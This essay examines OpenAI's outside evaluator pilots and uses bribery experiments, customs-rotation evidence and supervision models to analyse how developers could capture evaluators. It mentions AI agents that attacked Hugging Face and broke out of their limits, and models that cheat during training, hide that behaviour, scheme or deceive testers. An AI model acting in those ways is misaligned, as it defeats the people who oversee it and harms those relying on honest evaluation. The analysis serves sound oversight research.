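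Goodfire is hardly an evaluator. It helps OpenAI find and fix problems in training, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Debugging may well make the models safer, and an outsider who sees inside a training run may learn things that testing the finished model could not reveal. But OpenAI's researchers will be the main users of those findings, so Goodfire adds less to outside scrutiny than to OpenAI's own safety work.

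### How Apollo can use what employees say

Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a planned safety test. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest that this happened, or look for proof in the test results and other records it can see. If OpenAI declines and the records are inconclusive, Apollo has to leave the claim out. It can still report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

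There are good reasons for some rule of this kind. The engineer may have misremembered, or may not know that another team ran the test later. In either case, publishing the remark as a finding would be unfair to OpenAI and could also damage Apollo's reputation.

But attestation also gives the company a say in which testimony readers see, and it can expose the source. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that a test was skipped, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard, and if only two engineers knew about the test, it can easily guess who talked. After the October dismissals, engineers may not want to take that risk.

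If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. These options help an evaluator who already knows whom to ask, but they do little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company's knowledge, which is probably when an interview is most valuable.

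Apollo's right to report a refusal offers protection, but how much depends on how readily OpenAI attests to ordinary facts. If OpenAI confirms 19 of 20 statements, readers will want to know about the last one, but if it declines half of them citing confidentiality, readers will learn very little from any one refusal. Apollo could make the right more useful by publishing the number of requests and refusals, along with the subject of each.

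### What METR asked for

In October, METR had published its own proposals for the work developers should let it do. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three assessments. The first, an alignment assessment, would analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour. The second would examine whether internal agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them, and the third would measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

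For the experiments in these assessments, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code, "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones. METR's approach to incidents also involves reading transcripts and interviewing employees, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

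METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI agreed to something much smaller. METR will examine one run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever behaviour scores well is strengthened. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. In a footnote to its announcement, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

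The run is a reasonable choice. It is OpenAI's largest to date, so OpenAI did not just pick an easy one, and METR can look for failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Checkpoints also help with METR's question about suppressed evidence. If a model openly cheats halfway through training and stops by the end, METR can compare the two versions and investigate whether the model has changed or has just learned to hide the behaviour.

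But METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example, and the agreed work includes no such survey. Studying one training run may explain why a particular model tends to cheat, but it won't show how often OpenAI's agents have broken out of their limits elsewhere or how the company responded. The planned assessment of monitoring could address some of these questions. OpenAI intends it to be broader than the summer pilot, but in November the two sides had agreed to it only provisionally and had not settled its scope.

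METR's position is stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because its six employees embedded at Anthropic look at risk across the whole company. METR accepts no money from either developer, so its financial independence cannot explain the difference. The terms depend on what each developer is willing to grant.

### A broken pledge or a first step

Critics mainly object that the pilots do not provide what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. The three dismissed researchers also consider the agreements a retreat from the pledge and argue that the structure makes it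 easy for OpenAI to hide things.

The choice of tasks is an equally important weakness. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers checking this the primary function of an embedded evaluator. In its September document, OpenAI had asked whether teams followed the conditions of their safety cases. A company can allow thorough tests of its models without letting assessors examine its conduct, and the Hugging Face attack raised questions about both OpenAI's models and its conduct.

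Mother Jones argued that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors investigate, or let it dictate different terms to each of them. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its judgement with care, but the terms it describes largely match those the assessors published. Some variation is harmless, since an evaluator studying one training run needs different data from one reviewing a set of tests, but the lack of a common minimum for interviews and publication is harder to justify.

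OpenAI defends the pilots as a beginning. It says no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside experts, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also plans a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information about how test results affect release decisions.

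Some critics accept part of this defence. thezvi calls the four partners credible and their investigations valuable, and welcomes OpenAI's decision to act without being forced. OpenAI was under considerable pressure, however. It said the pilots supported its commitments under September's voluntary White House accord on AI, and California's attorney general sued the company in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, thinks the collaborations are reasonable if better access and broader scopes follow.

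The terms improved between summer and November. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in their monitoring pilot, whereas Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo will also spend four months on site, compared with three weeks for that pilot. These gains make the claim of a first step plausible, but the pledge is still broken for now, because Altman promised employee-like access without describing it as a distant goal. If OpenAI is serious about the next step, it should at least let assessors examine whether it complies with its safety commitments and speak to staff in confidence.

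### Which channels stay open

The pilots are strongest on financial independence. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI, so it cannot reward them with a higher fee. Goodfire is a harder case because, given the reported interest in buying it, OpenAI could one day offer its owners far more than any assessment fee. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but these offer little protection when the developer might buy the evaluator.

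OpenAI can still use continued access as a reward. Transluce's six weeks will end around the middle of January 2027, when it should be writing its report. OpenAI and Transluce intend to start the follow-on assessment early that year but had not finalised the details in November, so Transluce may be deciding how harshly to write while it negotiates for broader access. OpenAI could remove much of this pressure by signing the second agreement before it sees the first report. Transluce's promise to publish refused requests also helps, because OpenAI would find it harder to punish a critical report quietly.

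Under the agreements, OpenAI largely controls what the assessors study. It chose the four organisations, and each had to agree its task with the company before starting. METR has the most freedom within its task, but it needs OpenAI's consent to switch from the training run to the incidents it originally wanted to study. Even an honest report on a narrow question can mislead readers who take it as a verdict on the whole company.

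The publication terms give more protection. OpenAI cannot have a finding removed from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, and Transluce has editorial control apart from the agreed restrictions. But readers may see a conclusion without the evidence for it. They would then have to trust the evaluator, which makes its ties to OpenAI matter more.

Apollo has the strongest of those ties. Before the pilot, it had worked with OpenAI on several studies, including one that tested training methods meant to prevent models from scheming. That work gave Apollo expertise that a newcomer would need months to acquire, but it also means Apollo will be judging training at a company where it has research partners and, quite possibly, views of its own to defend. Four months on site will add to the familiarity, and the terms include nothing to reduce it.

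OpenAI has four outside assessors but does not rotate them. No other assessor replaces METR on the training run after a fixed time, and Transluce does not later take over Apollo's questions. Each organisation has its own task and negotiated its own terms, which may also weaken its bargaining position. If all four return in 2027 to continue the same work, each will have a longer relationship with OpenAI.

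The four also do not form a true panel. METR and Apollo come closest because both examine training. METR looks for misbehaviour in one large run, and Apollo studies whether training encourages models to subvert controls. If OpenAI gives Apollo checkpoints from METR's run, each could catch something that the other missed or played down. If it gives them different runs, a lenient report from either would probably go unchallenged. None of the four can block a release, so their influence depends on what they can publish and on whether anyone else has seen enough to contradict them.

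## A bribery experiment with and without rotation

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI rotates its outside evaluators, so the best evidence on rotation comes from public administration. In June 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of officials in posts vulnerable to corruption. In a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn, the economist Klaus Abbink tested whether rotation would reduce bribery (*Staff Rotation*, 1999). A journal published the study in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

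It was not obvious beforehand whether rotation would reduce bribery. People who expect to meet again have a reason to keep a corrupt bargain. But cities had used bribes to win the right to host the Olympic Games without any prospect of dealing with the same committee members again, and strangers in other experiments had often repaid trust. Experiments comparing fixed and changing groups in games where people pay into a common fund had produced mixed results.

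### The rules of the game

Nine people in each session played firms and nine played officials. They were mostly students, and the instructions called them "player 1" and "player 2" and never mentioned bribery. They played 30 rounds in pairs, each of which went as follows:

1. The firm offers the official between 0 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Any offer above zero costs the firm a fee of 2 talers, even if the official turns it down.
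2. The official accepts or rejects the offer. If the official accepts, the firm pays the amount and the official receives three times as much.
3. An accepted bribe carries a 0.3 per cent risk of disqualification. Both players then lose all the talers they have earned and stop playing.
4. The official chooses between an honest decision, which gives both players 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which gives the firm 56 and the official 30. A manipulated decision also takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other participants.

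The others lose 48 talers in total, which is always more than the pair gains. The pair's own earnings depend on the bribe:

| | Honest decision | Manipulated decision |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30 |
| Bribe of 6, rejected | Firm 34, official 36 | Firm 54, official 30 |
| Bribe of 6, accepted | Firm 28, official 54 | Firm 48, official 48 |

Abbink tripled the bribe's value to the recipient so that no firm could end up with negative earnings by paying bribes. This rule fits access to AI models better than cash, because a developer may lose little by giving an evaluator another month with an unreleased model, while the evaluator may gain a great deal.

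Standard theory predicts no bribes. Once the official has the money, an honest decision pays 6 talers more than a manipulated one, whatever the size of the bribe, so a firm that foresees this doesn't offer one. Playing 30 rounds doesn't change the prediction, because everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to keep a bargain in round 30, so nobody has one in round 29 either, and so on back to the first round.

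A small bribe is enough to compensate the official. A player who earned 36 talers in every round would finish with 1,080, so a 0.3 per cent risk of losing everything costs about 3 talers. Adding the 6 talers lost by manipulating the decision gives a *d* of about 9. A bribe of 4 talers is worth 12 to the official, which more than covers this. The obstacle is that the firm has to pay first and so must trust the official.

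### Fixed pairs and changing pairs

In an earlier study, Abbink, Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner had kept the same firm and official together for all 30 rounds. In the new experiment, held in March 1999, the computer rematched firms and officials at random after every round. Players never learned whom they were facing, so a firm could not reward or punish an official for earlier rounds.

Bribery was common in the fixed pairs, contrary to the theoretical prediction. Firms offered 2.93 talers on average, and officials manipulated the decision in 43.3 per cent of rounds. With rotation, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and the share of manipulated decisions to 14.3 per cent. Many fixed pairs had settled on a bribe of 6 talers, which leaves both players with 48 talers if the official manipulates the decision in return. Under rotation, firms almost never offered 6 talers, and in two thirds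 of rounds they offered nothing.

Officials rejected bribes about as often with rotation as without it, but under rotation those who accepted one more often kept the money and decided honestly. This finding is less secure than the others because rotation also lowered the offers. When Abbink compared low and high offers separately, the difference was only weakly significant for high offers and not significant for low ones.

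Firms learned from these disappointments. In fixed pairs, they offered 3.43 talers more on average after a manipulated decision than after an honest one. Under rotation, the gap shrank to 1.20 talers. Even so, 16 of the 18 firms that had seen both kinds of decision offered more after a manipulated one, although the next official was usually someone else. They seem to have taken one official's conduct as a sign of what the others would do. That is sensible, because even ignoring the risk of disqualification, a firm that pays 6 talers needs at least 40 per cent of officials to deliver to break even.

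The samples were small. The fixed pairs gave 18 independent observations, and the rotation sessions gave only nine, because their 54 participants met repeatedly as firms and officials within groups of six. The falls in offers and in manipulated decisions were still statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, though not its exact size. Participants were not randomly assigned to fixed pairs or rotation, because the fixed-pair data came from the earlier study. But both studies used the same software and almost the same instructions, which makes a hidden difference between the groups less likely.

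It is harder to say how closely students playing anonymously for small sums resemble officials with careers. In the earlier study, the damage to other participants had virtually no effect on behaviour, but the 0.3 per cent risk of disqualification clearly reduced bribery. People who know their victims, or who think of their actions as corruption, might be more scrupulous. The experiment also left out the cost of training replacements and gave officials no way to report a firm that tried to bribe them.

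### When a corrupt bargain holds

Real officials and firms usually know each other's names, so rotation works less well than it did in Bonn. To see why, suppose the game continues indefinitely and a firm pays a given official 6 talers whenever they meet, but never bribes that official again if the official takes the money and decides honestly.

Cheating the firm earns the official 54 talers instead of 48, a gain of 6. At each later meeting the official gets 36 instead of 48, a loss of 12. How much that loss matters depends on two numbers. One is *q*, the chance that the two meet in any later round. The other is *δ*, the weight the official puts on the next round compared with this one, so that with a *δ* of 0.9, 10 talers in the next round are worth 9 now. The later meetings then add up to *qδ* + *qδ*² + *qδ*³ and so on, which equals *qδ*/(1 − *δ*). The official keeps the bargain if

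6 ≤ 12*qδ*/(1 − *δ*), which is the same as *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*).

In a fixed pair, *q* is 1 and *δ* has to be at least 1/3. If the firm meets one of four officials at random and recognises each of them, *q* is 1/4 and *δ* has to reach 2/3. (The risk of disqualification would raise these thresholds slightly.)

| Officials in the pool | Chance of meeting again in a given round (*q*) | Lowest *δ* at which the bargain holds |
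|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1/20 | 0.91 |

Rotation therefore makes the bargain harder to sustain, but a patient official can sustain it even in a large pool. With a *δ* of 0.95, it holds in a pool of up to 38. *δ* depends on the official's patience, the time between rounds and whether the official expects the arrangement to last. If rounds are a few months apart and nobody expects them to stop, *δ* is close to 1 and a pool of four does little to prevent the bargain.

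A firm can also offset the effect of rotation by paying a larger bribe. With a bribe of 9 instead of 6, the official has 21 talers to lose at each later meeting, and the threshold in a pool of four falls from 0.67 to 0.53. The firm still earns 45 talers, compared with 36 if it doesn't bribe. Firms in Bonn had no reason to try this, because the officials were anonymous and so had no reputation with them to lose.

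A shared blacklist would cancel the effect of rotation. Suppose firms tell each other which officials have cheated, and none of them bribes an official on the list. An official who cheats one firm then loses 12 talers in every later round, whichever firm comes next. In effect, *q* returns to 1 and the threshold drops back to 1/3. Firms have little reason to break the blacklist, because each expects a listed official to cheat it too.

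### Later experiments

Two later studies found that rotation changes officials' behaviour more reliably than firms'. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, ran bribery experiments in both countries. Officials in both were less likely to return the favour when their partners changed. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. The effect on Chinese firms was not statistically significant. Bühren suggests that norms of reciprocity and trust in Chinese business led firms to expect even a stranger to return the favour. That would fit the results, but the lack of a significant effect in one experiment could also be due to chance.

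Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. The repeated-game account can't fully explain this, because it relies on officials being tempted to keep the bribe without returning the favour.

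It seems odd that firms kept offering bribes when officials rarely accepted them. Fišar and colleagues found this consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little. Because the offers continued, anyone who measured corruption by counting attempted bribes would have concluded that rotation had failed.

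### Rotation in customs

In 2016, 13 of 20 countries told a G20 working group that they rotated customs staff, according to *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* (Bergin, 2023), a review for an anti-corruption research service. Nearly all the evidence Bergin found in favour of rotation came from economic models and laboratory experiments.

The most striking field report comes from Moldova, whose customs administration moved 168 people in the second half of 2002. After 80 per cent of the staff at the Cahul office had moved, the office reportedly collected more in one week than in the whole previous month. But this figure comes from the administration itself, and officers who have just seen colleagues replaced may behave better for a while, whoever they are dealing with. In Kenya, about 70 per cent of 107 customs workers agreed that rotation had increased revenue,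 but this measures only their opinion.

Bergin also collected cases where rotation failed. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks quickly adapted when officers moved to new border crossings. Several rounds of rotation in Shenzhen failed to stop a corrupt customs division, which had copied its bribery practices from other divisions. In Mexico, a customs official sold the secret rotation schedule to criminal groups.

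Middlemen can also profit from rotation. Bergin describes an economic model by G. Bayar in which firms find it too costly to get to know each new official, so a broker who stays put does it for them and sells the connection to many clients. Because the broker spreads the cost over many bribes, rotation can increase corruption. Rotation then reduces corruption only if officials move too quickly for the broker to form connections with them.

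The most detailed evidence comes from Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, where about 16 inspectors dealt repeatedly with 46 customs brokers, who file import papers for companies. A computer was supposed to assign each set of papers to an inspector at random, allowing for how fast each one worked. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) found that about 10 per cent of the sets went to inspectors who handled a particular broker's papers far more often than chance would explain. These inspectors cleared the papers faster and reported less fraud, although the shipments carried a higher risk of tax evasion.

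Chalendard and colleagues could not observe bribes, but they inferred that brokers were paying customs IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted. An inspector's length of service in the port was by far the strongest predictor of suspicious pairings between brokers and inspectors, and new arrivals were much less involved. That supports rotating inspectors, although corrupt inspectors may also have stayed longer because the post was lucrative. The inspectors most involved collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they had secured the most valuable shipments, so their records made them look like top performers.

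In November 2017 the customs service handed the draw to an outside company, GasyNet, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they came back after about four months. IT staff had apparently switched off the message notifying GasyNet of new papers for about 7 per cent of papers, which therefore never entered the draw. Brokers whose papers bypassed it tended to get the same inspectors as before. In the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, three of the researchers recall strikes and personal threats in response to the reform, and argue that officials who attempt such reforms need protection from retaliation.

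Tunisia's customs service also assigns officials to shipments by computer, apparently at random. For *Corruption Dynamics in International Trade*, Leone, Grubman and Mbarek (2022) recruited 18 traders, who reported confidentially on what they paid. Despite random assignment, illicit money changed hands in 57 per cent of transactions. Because traders could not choose their officials, the researchers could isolate the effect of past meetings. The longer a trader and an official had dealt with each other, the more tax the trader evaded and the smaller the bribe.

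The traders may not represent Tunisian traders in general, since the researchers found some of them through colleagues. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who monitors independence by looking for side payments, because the payments can shrink while the damage grows as two people come to trust each other.

Shorter postings might also encourage extortion. J-PAL's *Crunch Time*, an outline for research in Tunisia, raises the possibility that officials who will soon leave have more reason to extort money while they can. This is less of a worry with AI evaluators, who can rarely extort anything from a developer.

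### Rotating AI evaluators

AI evaluation lacks the anonymity of the Bonn laboratory. Developers know the few dozen evaluators by name, and the leading developers would stay in place through every rotation. If OpenAI drew one of its four current assessors at random each year, each would have a one in four chance of returning in any year, and OpenAI would remember how that assessor had behaved. With the taler payoffs in the worked example, a corrupt bargain would survive if the assessor's *δ* was at least 2/3. Nobody knows the real payoffs, and assessors on short pilots may not expect to be invited back, which lowers *δ*. But a developer that wanted loyalty could raise it again by hinting at a long partnership.

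Developers wouldn't even have to exchange a blacklist, because evaluators publish reports under their own names. Anthropic can read how Apollo Research treated OpenAI before deciding how much to show Apollo. Keeping reports secret would be a poor remedy, since publication is an advisory evaluator's main power.

Limiting the rewards developers can offer would be better than rotating evaluators. The formula multiplies the later reward by the chance of meeting again, so cutting the reward from 12 talers to 3 has the same effect as moving from a single official to a pool of four. A standard contract that fixed every evaluator's access, working time and computing would reduce the reward and let an evaluator who already knows the developer's systems stay.

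Banning evaluators from ever returning to the same developer would reduce *q* to zero, as long as other developers didn't punish them in its place. But with four qualified organisations and one-year terms, a developer would run out of evaluators after four years.

A random draw from a pool also can't protect an assessment that is left out of the draw, a weakness that also appeared at the port of Toamasina. Developers decide when a changed model counts as a new release, and they can use a model internally for months without releasing it, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. At the port, GasyNet caught the missing papers by comparing its own list each day with the customs service's record of cleared goods. Whoever ran a draw for AI evaluators would need a similar record of the models a developer is training and using.

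## Bargaining with evaluators one after another

Rotation changes which evaluator a developer has to win over, but not what each evaluator gains or loses by reporting honestly. Economists have studied these incentives since the 1980s with a model in which an agent does the work, a supervisor checks it, and a principal relies on the supervisor's report. In AI evaluation, the developer is the agent, the evaluator is the supervisor, and the principal is whoever acts on the result, such as a government deciding whether to allow a release. Later models include several supervisors whom the agent must get past, and are used to calculate the cost of winning them all over.

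### The price of an honest report

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published in a journal in 1986) introduced the three-party model. In one of its examples, an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and tells the factory owner how many are faulty. As long as the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed wage is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer earns the same whatever he reports and has no reason to lie.

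If the worker can reward the engineer in secret, the fixed wage stops working, because the engineer loses nothing by hiding faults and gains whatever the worker offers. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner sees only that the pieces have arrived, the engineer's reports are worthless and the owner shouldn't hire him. Tirole expected most secret rewards to be something other than money. He also thought that long relationships help supervisors and agents collude, which he saw as one reason consulting firms and mobile corps of civil servants exist.

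To keep the supervisor honest, the principal must offer a reward for evidence that, added to the supervisor's cost of misreporting *d*, exceeds what the agent would pay to hide the evidence. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is worth 80 to a developer and the evaluator's *d* is 12 (the numbers here and in the later examples are invented). The developer would pay up to 80 for silence, so the principal has to offer slightly more than 68. The principal pays only when evidence turns up, so if that happens in one assessment out of ten, the average payment is about 6.8 per assessment.

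The supervisor's reward for honest reporting has to grow with the agent's stake in the report. Mishra's (2004) survey of the field, *Corruption*, explains that possible collusion therefore limits how strongly a principal can reward or punish the agent based on the supervisor's findings. A veto over releases is a very strong incentive of this kind. A principal can also reduce the scope for collusion by giving the supervisor less discretion, as in Mishra's example of tax offices that cross-check returns by computer.

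Nobody currently pays AI evaluators for finding problems. METR's donors give it the same amount whatever it finds, like the fixed wage in Tirole's factory. That keeps METR honest only if developers have nothing to offer it themselves, but they can offer access to their models.

Tirole noted one exception. Secret rewards do no harm if the supervisor bears the full financial result of the agent's work and doesn't mind the risk, because hiding a fault then hurts only the supervisor. An insurer that evaluated a model and then covered the damage the model caused would come close to this. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer, so it would have too little reason to worry about the worst risks.

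A developer can also pay an evaluator not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. In the example, an evaluator who agrees not to look gives up a one in ten chance of earning 68, worth 6.8 on average, while the developer avoids a one in ten chance of losing 80, worth 8. The difference of 1.2 is one tenth of the evaluator's *d*. A deal is therefore possible if running a narrow test troubles the evaluator's conscience less than filing a false report, as it probably does for most people. Such a deal is also much harder to detect, since evaluators often have innocent reasons for a narrow test, such as having only four days.

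### Who checks the evaluator

Part of *d* is the penalty an evaluator expects for misreporting, and somebody has to impose it. In *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* (1992), Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra pointed out that an inspector who takes a bribe may face a second inspector, whom he can bribe too. The first bargain depends on how the second would go, and the second on a possible third. They found that the conditions for controlling corruption differ from conventional wisdom.

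Suppose an evaluator is offered a side payment worth 10. An overseer has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it and can impose a penalty of 60. If the overseer is honest, the evaluator would expect to lose 12 by accepting, and so refuses. If the overseer will drop the case for a payment of 30, the expected loss is only 6 and the evaluator accepts. To restore the deterrent, the principal has to raise the penalty or the chance of discovery by at least two thirds, or find an overseer who won't settle.

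AI evaluators have hardly any overseers to bribe. No body licenses them or fines them for a lenient report, so their *d* consists mostly of reputation and conscience. Leicht's proposal that the government oversee evaluators would add a formal penalty, but officials who hope to work for a developer later might settle for less than the full penalty. Publishing the evidence is safer in this respect, because a developer can make an arrangement with one overseer but not with every researcher who might download the test results and find the mistake.

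### Splitting the evidence

A principal can divide the work among several supervisors instead of paying one supervisor more. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that splitting regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture. Each regulator then has less discretion to abuse, and competition between them makes it easier for the principal to keep them honest. The result holds when the regulators offer collusive deals that the firm accepts whatever its characteristics, so that its answer reveals nothing about them. However, separation also makes it harder for the regulators to coordinate.

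Whether this works for AI depends on whether each evaluator's evidence is enough to prove a problem by itself. Suppose a model has learned to deceive its testers, and METR can see signs of this in the training records while Apollo Research can see signs in the company's incident reports. If either set of records would prove the problem, the developer has to silence both evaluators. If proving it takes both sets, the developer only has to silence one, and splitting the access has made its task easier. Evaluators therefore need overlapping access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly not given theirs.

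### Vetoes in a row

Overlapping evaluators protect most when each of them can stop the release. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is worth *V* to its developer, and that each of *n* evaluators can veto the release and would do so if honest. Misreporting costs each evaluator *d*. The developer bargains with them one at a time, splits the gain from each deal equally with that evaluator, and cannot recover earlier payments.

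The calculation runs backwards from the last evaluator. Earlier payments are gone by then, so the developer still stands to gain all of *V*. It has to cover the last evaluator's *d*, and the two split the remaining *V* − *d*. The developer's half of that is all it can hope for when it bargains with the evaluator before, where it again has to cover *d* and split the rest. The developer's prospects shrink with each step back, and it can capture everyone only if

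*V* > (2ⁿ − 1)*d*.

With a *V* of 80 and a *d* of 12, a single evaluator receives 46, which is 12 for the misreporting plus half of the remaining 68. The developer keeps 34. If there are two evaluators, the first bargains over those 34 and receives 23, which leaves the developer with 11. A third evaluator added at the front of the line would bargain over those 11, which is less than its *d* of 12. The developer can therefore capture two evaluators but not three, and a developer that foresees this doesn't try to capture three.

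A joint deal is much cheaper. If the developer can negotiate with all of the evaluators at once, before it has paid any of them, *V* only has to exceed *nd*.

| Evaluators with a veto | Lowest *V* for separate deals (*d* = 12) | Lowest *V* for a joint deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 84 | 36 |
| 4 | 180 | 48 |

With a *V* of 80, a joint deal easily captures three evaluators and would still capture six. A go-between could arrange such a deal. *Strategic analysis of petty corruption with an intermediary*, by Lambert-Mogiliansky, Majumdar and Radner, models a go-between who obtains every approval an applicant needs for a single fee. In AI evaluation, a lead evaluator that hired the others as subcontractors could play this role, because it would control their pay and could speak for all of them. Separate contracts and a rule against discussing terms would make a joint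 deal harder.

Vetoes matter more here than the number of evaluators. If any one evaluator's approval is enough, *V* only has to exceed the lowest *d* in the group, and adding evaluators makes capture easier because a new one may have a lower *d* than all the others.

The order of bargaining also matters. Suppose the three evaluators have *d* values of 6, 12 and 18, the same total as before. If the developer meets them from least to most scrupulous, it can capture all three if *V* exceeds 66. In the opposite order, *V* has to exceed 102, because the first evaluator bargains over the smallest gain and a high *d* is hardest to cover there. A developer with a *V* of 80 would therefore succeed if it could set the order, but fail if someone else put the most scrupulous evaluator first.

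Much of the protection depends on the assumption that the developer pays each evaluator before the next one decides. If it can promise rewards that fall due only after the release, it loses nothing when a later evaluator refuses. Separate deals then require no higher a *V* than a joint deal, and 80 is again enough for three evaluators. The side payments developers can most easily offer are of this kind. An invitation to test next year's model, or a contract for the following assessment, requires no payment today, and the developer can withhold it if the release fails. Developers can therefore overcome a chain of vetoes more easily by promising future access than by paying cash in advance.

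### Checkpoints in Aceh

The closest real-world test of the chain is a study of Indonesian truck drivers. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009), Olken and Barron sent surveyors along on 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh. The surveyors observed more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station staff. Drivers paid about $40 per trip, or 13 per cent of the trip's cost. Like the developer in the example, a driver has to pass every checkpoint to deliver the cargo and can't get earlier payments back.

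If officers bargain over what a trip is still worth, those near the destination should get more, because the driver has fewer payments left to make. To separate this from differences between checkpoints, Olken and Barron compared payments at the same checkpoints on trips in opposite directions. On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, payments rose by 16 per cent over the trip. They found no clear pattern on the road from Banda Aceh. That road had fewer checkpoints, and it passes through several other cities, so officers may not have known how far a truck was going.

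The 16 per cent rise supports the theory, but the effect is far smaller than in the example, where the last of two evaluators gets twice as much as the first. Olken and Barron calculated that, if their model is right, each officer captured only about 0.5 per cent of the gain from letting a truck through, a low share that they called a puzzle. Repeated meetings between drivers and officers might explain it, since drivers who made more trips paid less. But payments didn't change systematically just before checkpoints closed, as they should have if the prospect of future meetings had been holding them down.

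The share is crucial for AI evaluation. If each evaluator gets a fraction *a* of the gain instead of half, the developer can capture three of them whenever

*V* > *d*[1 + 1/(1 − *a*) + 1/(1 − *a*)²].

| Evaluator's share of each gain | Lowest *V* for capturing three in turn (*d* = 12) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent, as in Aceh | 36.2 |
| 10 per cent | 40.1 |
| 25 per cent | 49.3 |
| 50 per cent | 84 |
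| 75 per cent | 252 |

With a *V* of 80, three vetoes stop the developer only if each evaluator can claim about 48 per cent of the gain or more. At the share found in Aceh, bargaining one by one costs the developer hardly more than a joint deal. AI evaluators are small and depend on developers for access, so their share is probably closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. A veto would improve their bargaining position, but nobody knows by how much, so counting on more protection than *nd* would be unwise.

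After a peace agreement ended a 30-year civil war in Aceh, the Indonesian government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from the province, and many checkpoints closed. Officers at the remaining checkpoints began to charge more, including those in neighbouring North Sumatra, which the withdrawal didn't affect. Olken and Barron estimate that an 80 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints reduced total payments by only 51 per cent.

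In the example, going from two vetoes to one halves the number of evaluators to pay but reduces total payments by only a third, from 69 to 46. A regulator that tried to limit side payments by cutting the number of evaluators with a veto would make each remaining one more expensive to capture. It would also make capture possible for developers who could not previously afford it.

### Extortion of safe developers

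Most of the payments in Aceh were not bribes for overlooking an offence. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of more than 5,000 payments at checkpoints. Weigh stations had a genuine purpose, since 84 per cent of the trucks were more than 5 per cent over the legal limit. But only 3 per cent of these trucks got a ticket, and the rest paid a bribe. Two thirds of the trucks that weren't overweight at all also paid.

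Evaluators with a veto could do the same to a developer whose model is safe. Suppose two evaluators each threaten to block the release, lose nothing by blocking it, and again split each gain equally with the developer. The second evaluator takes 40 of the 80 that the release is worth, and the first takes 20 of the remaining 40. The developer is left with 20, although it had a right to the full 80.

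This also gives the developer less reason to make its model safe. With the same two evaluators, a developer with an unsafe model would keep 11, so safety is worth only 9 to it, compared with 80 if the evaluators were honest. A developer that could make its model safe at a cost of 15 would do so under honest evaluators, but not under corrupt ones. Mishra makes the same point about taxes, where people have less reason to pay what they owe if they expect inspectors to extort money from them anyway.

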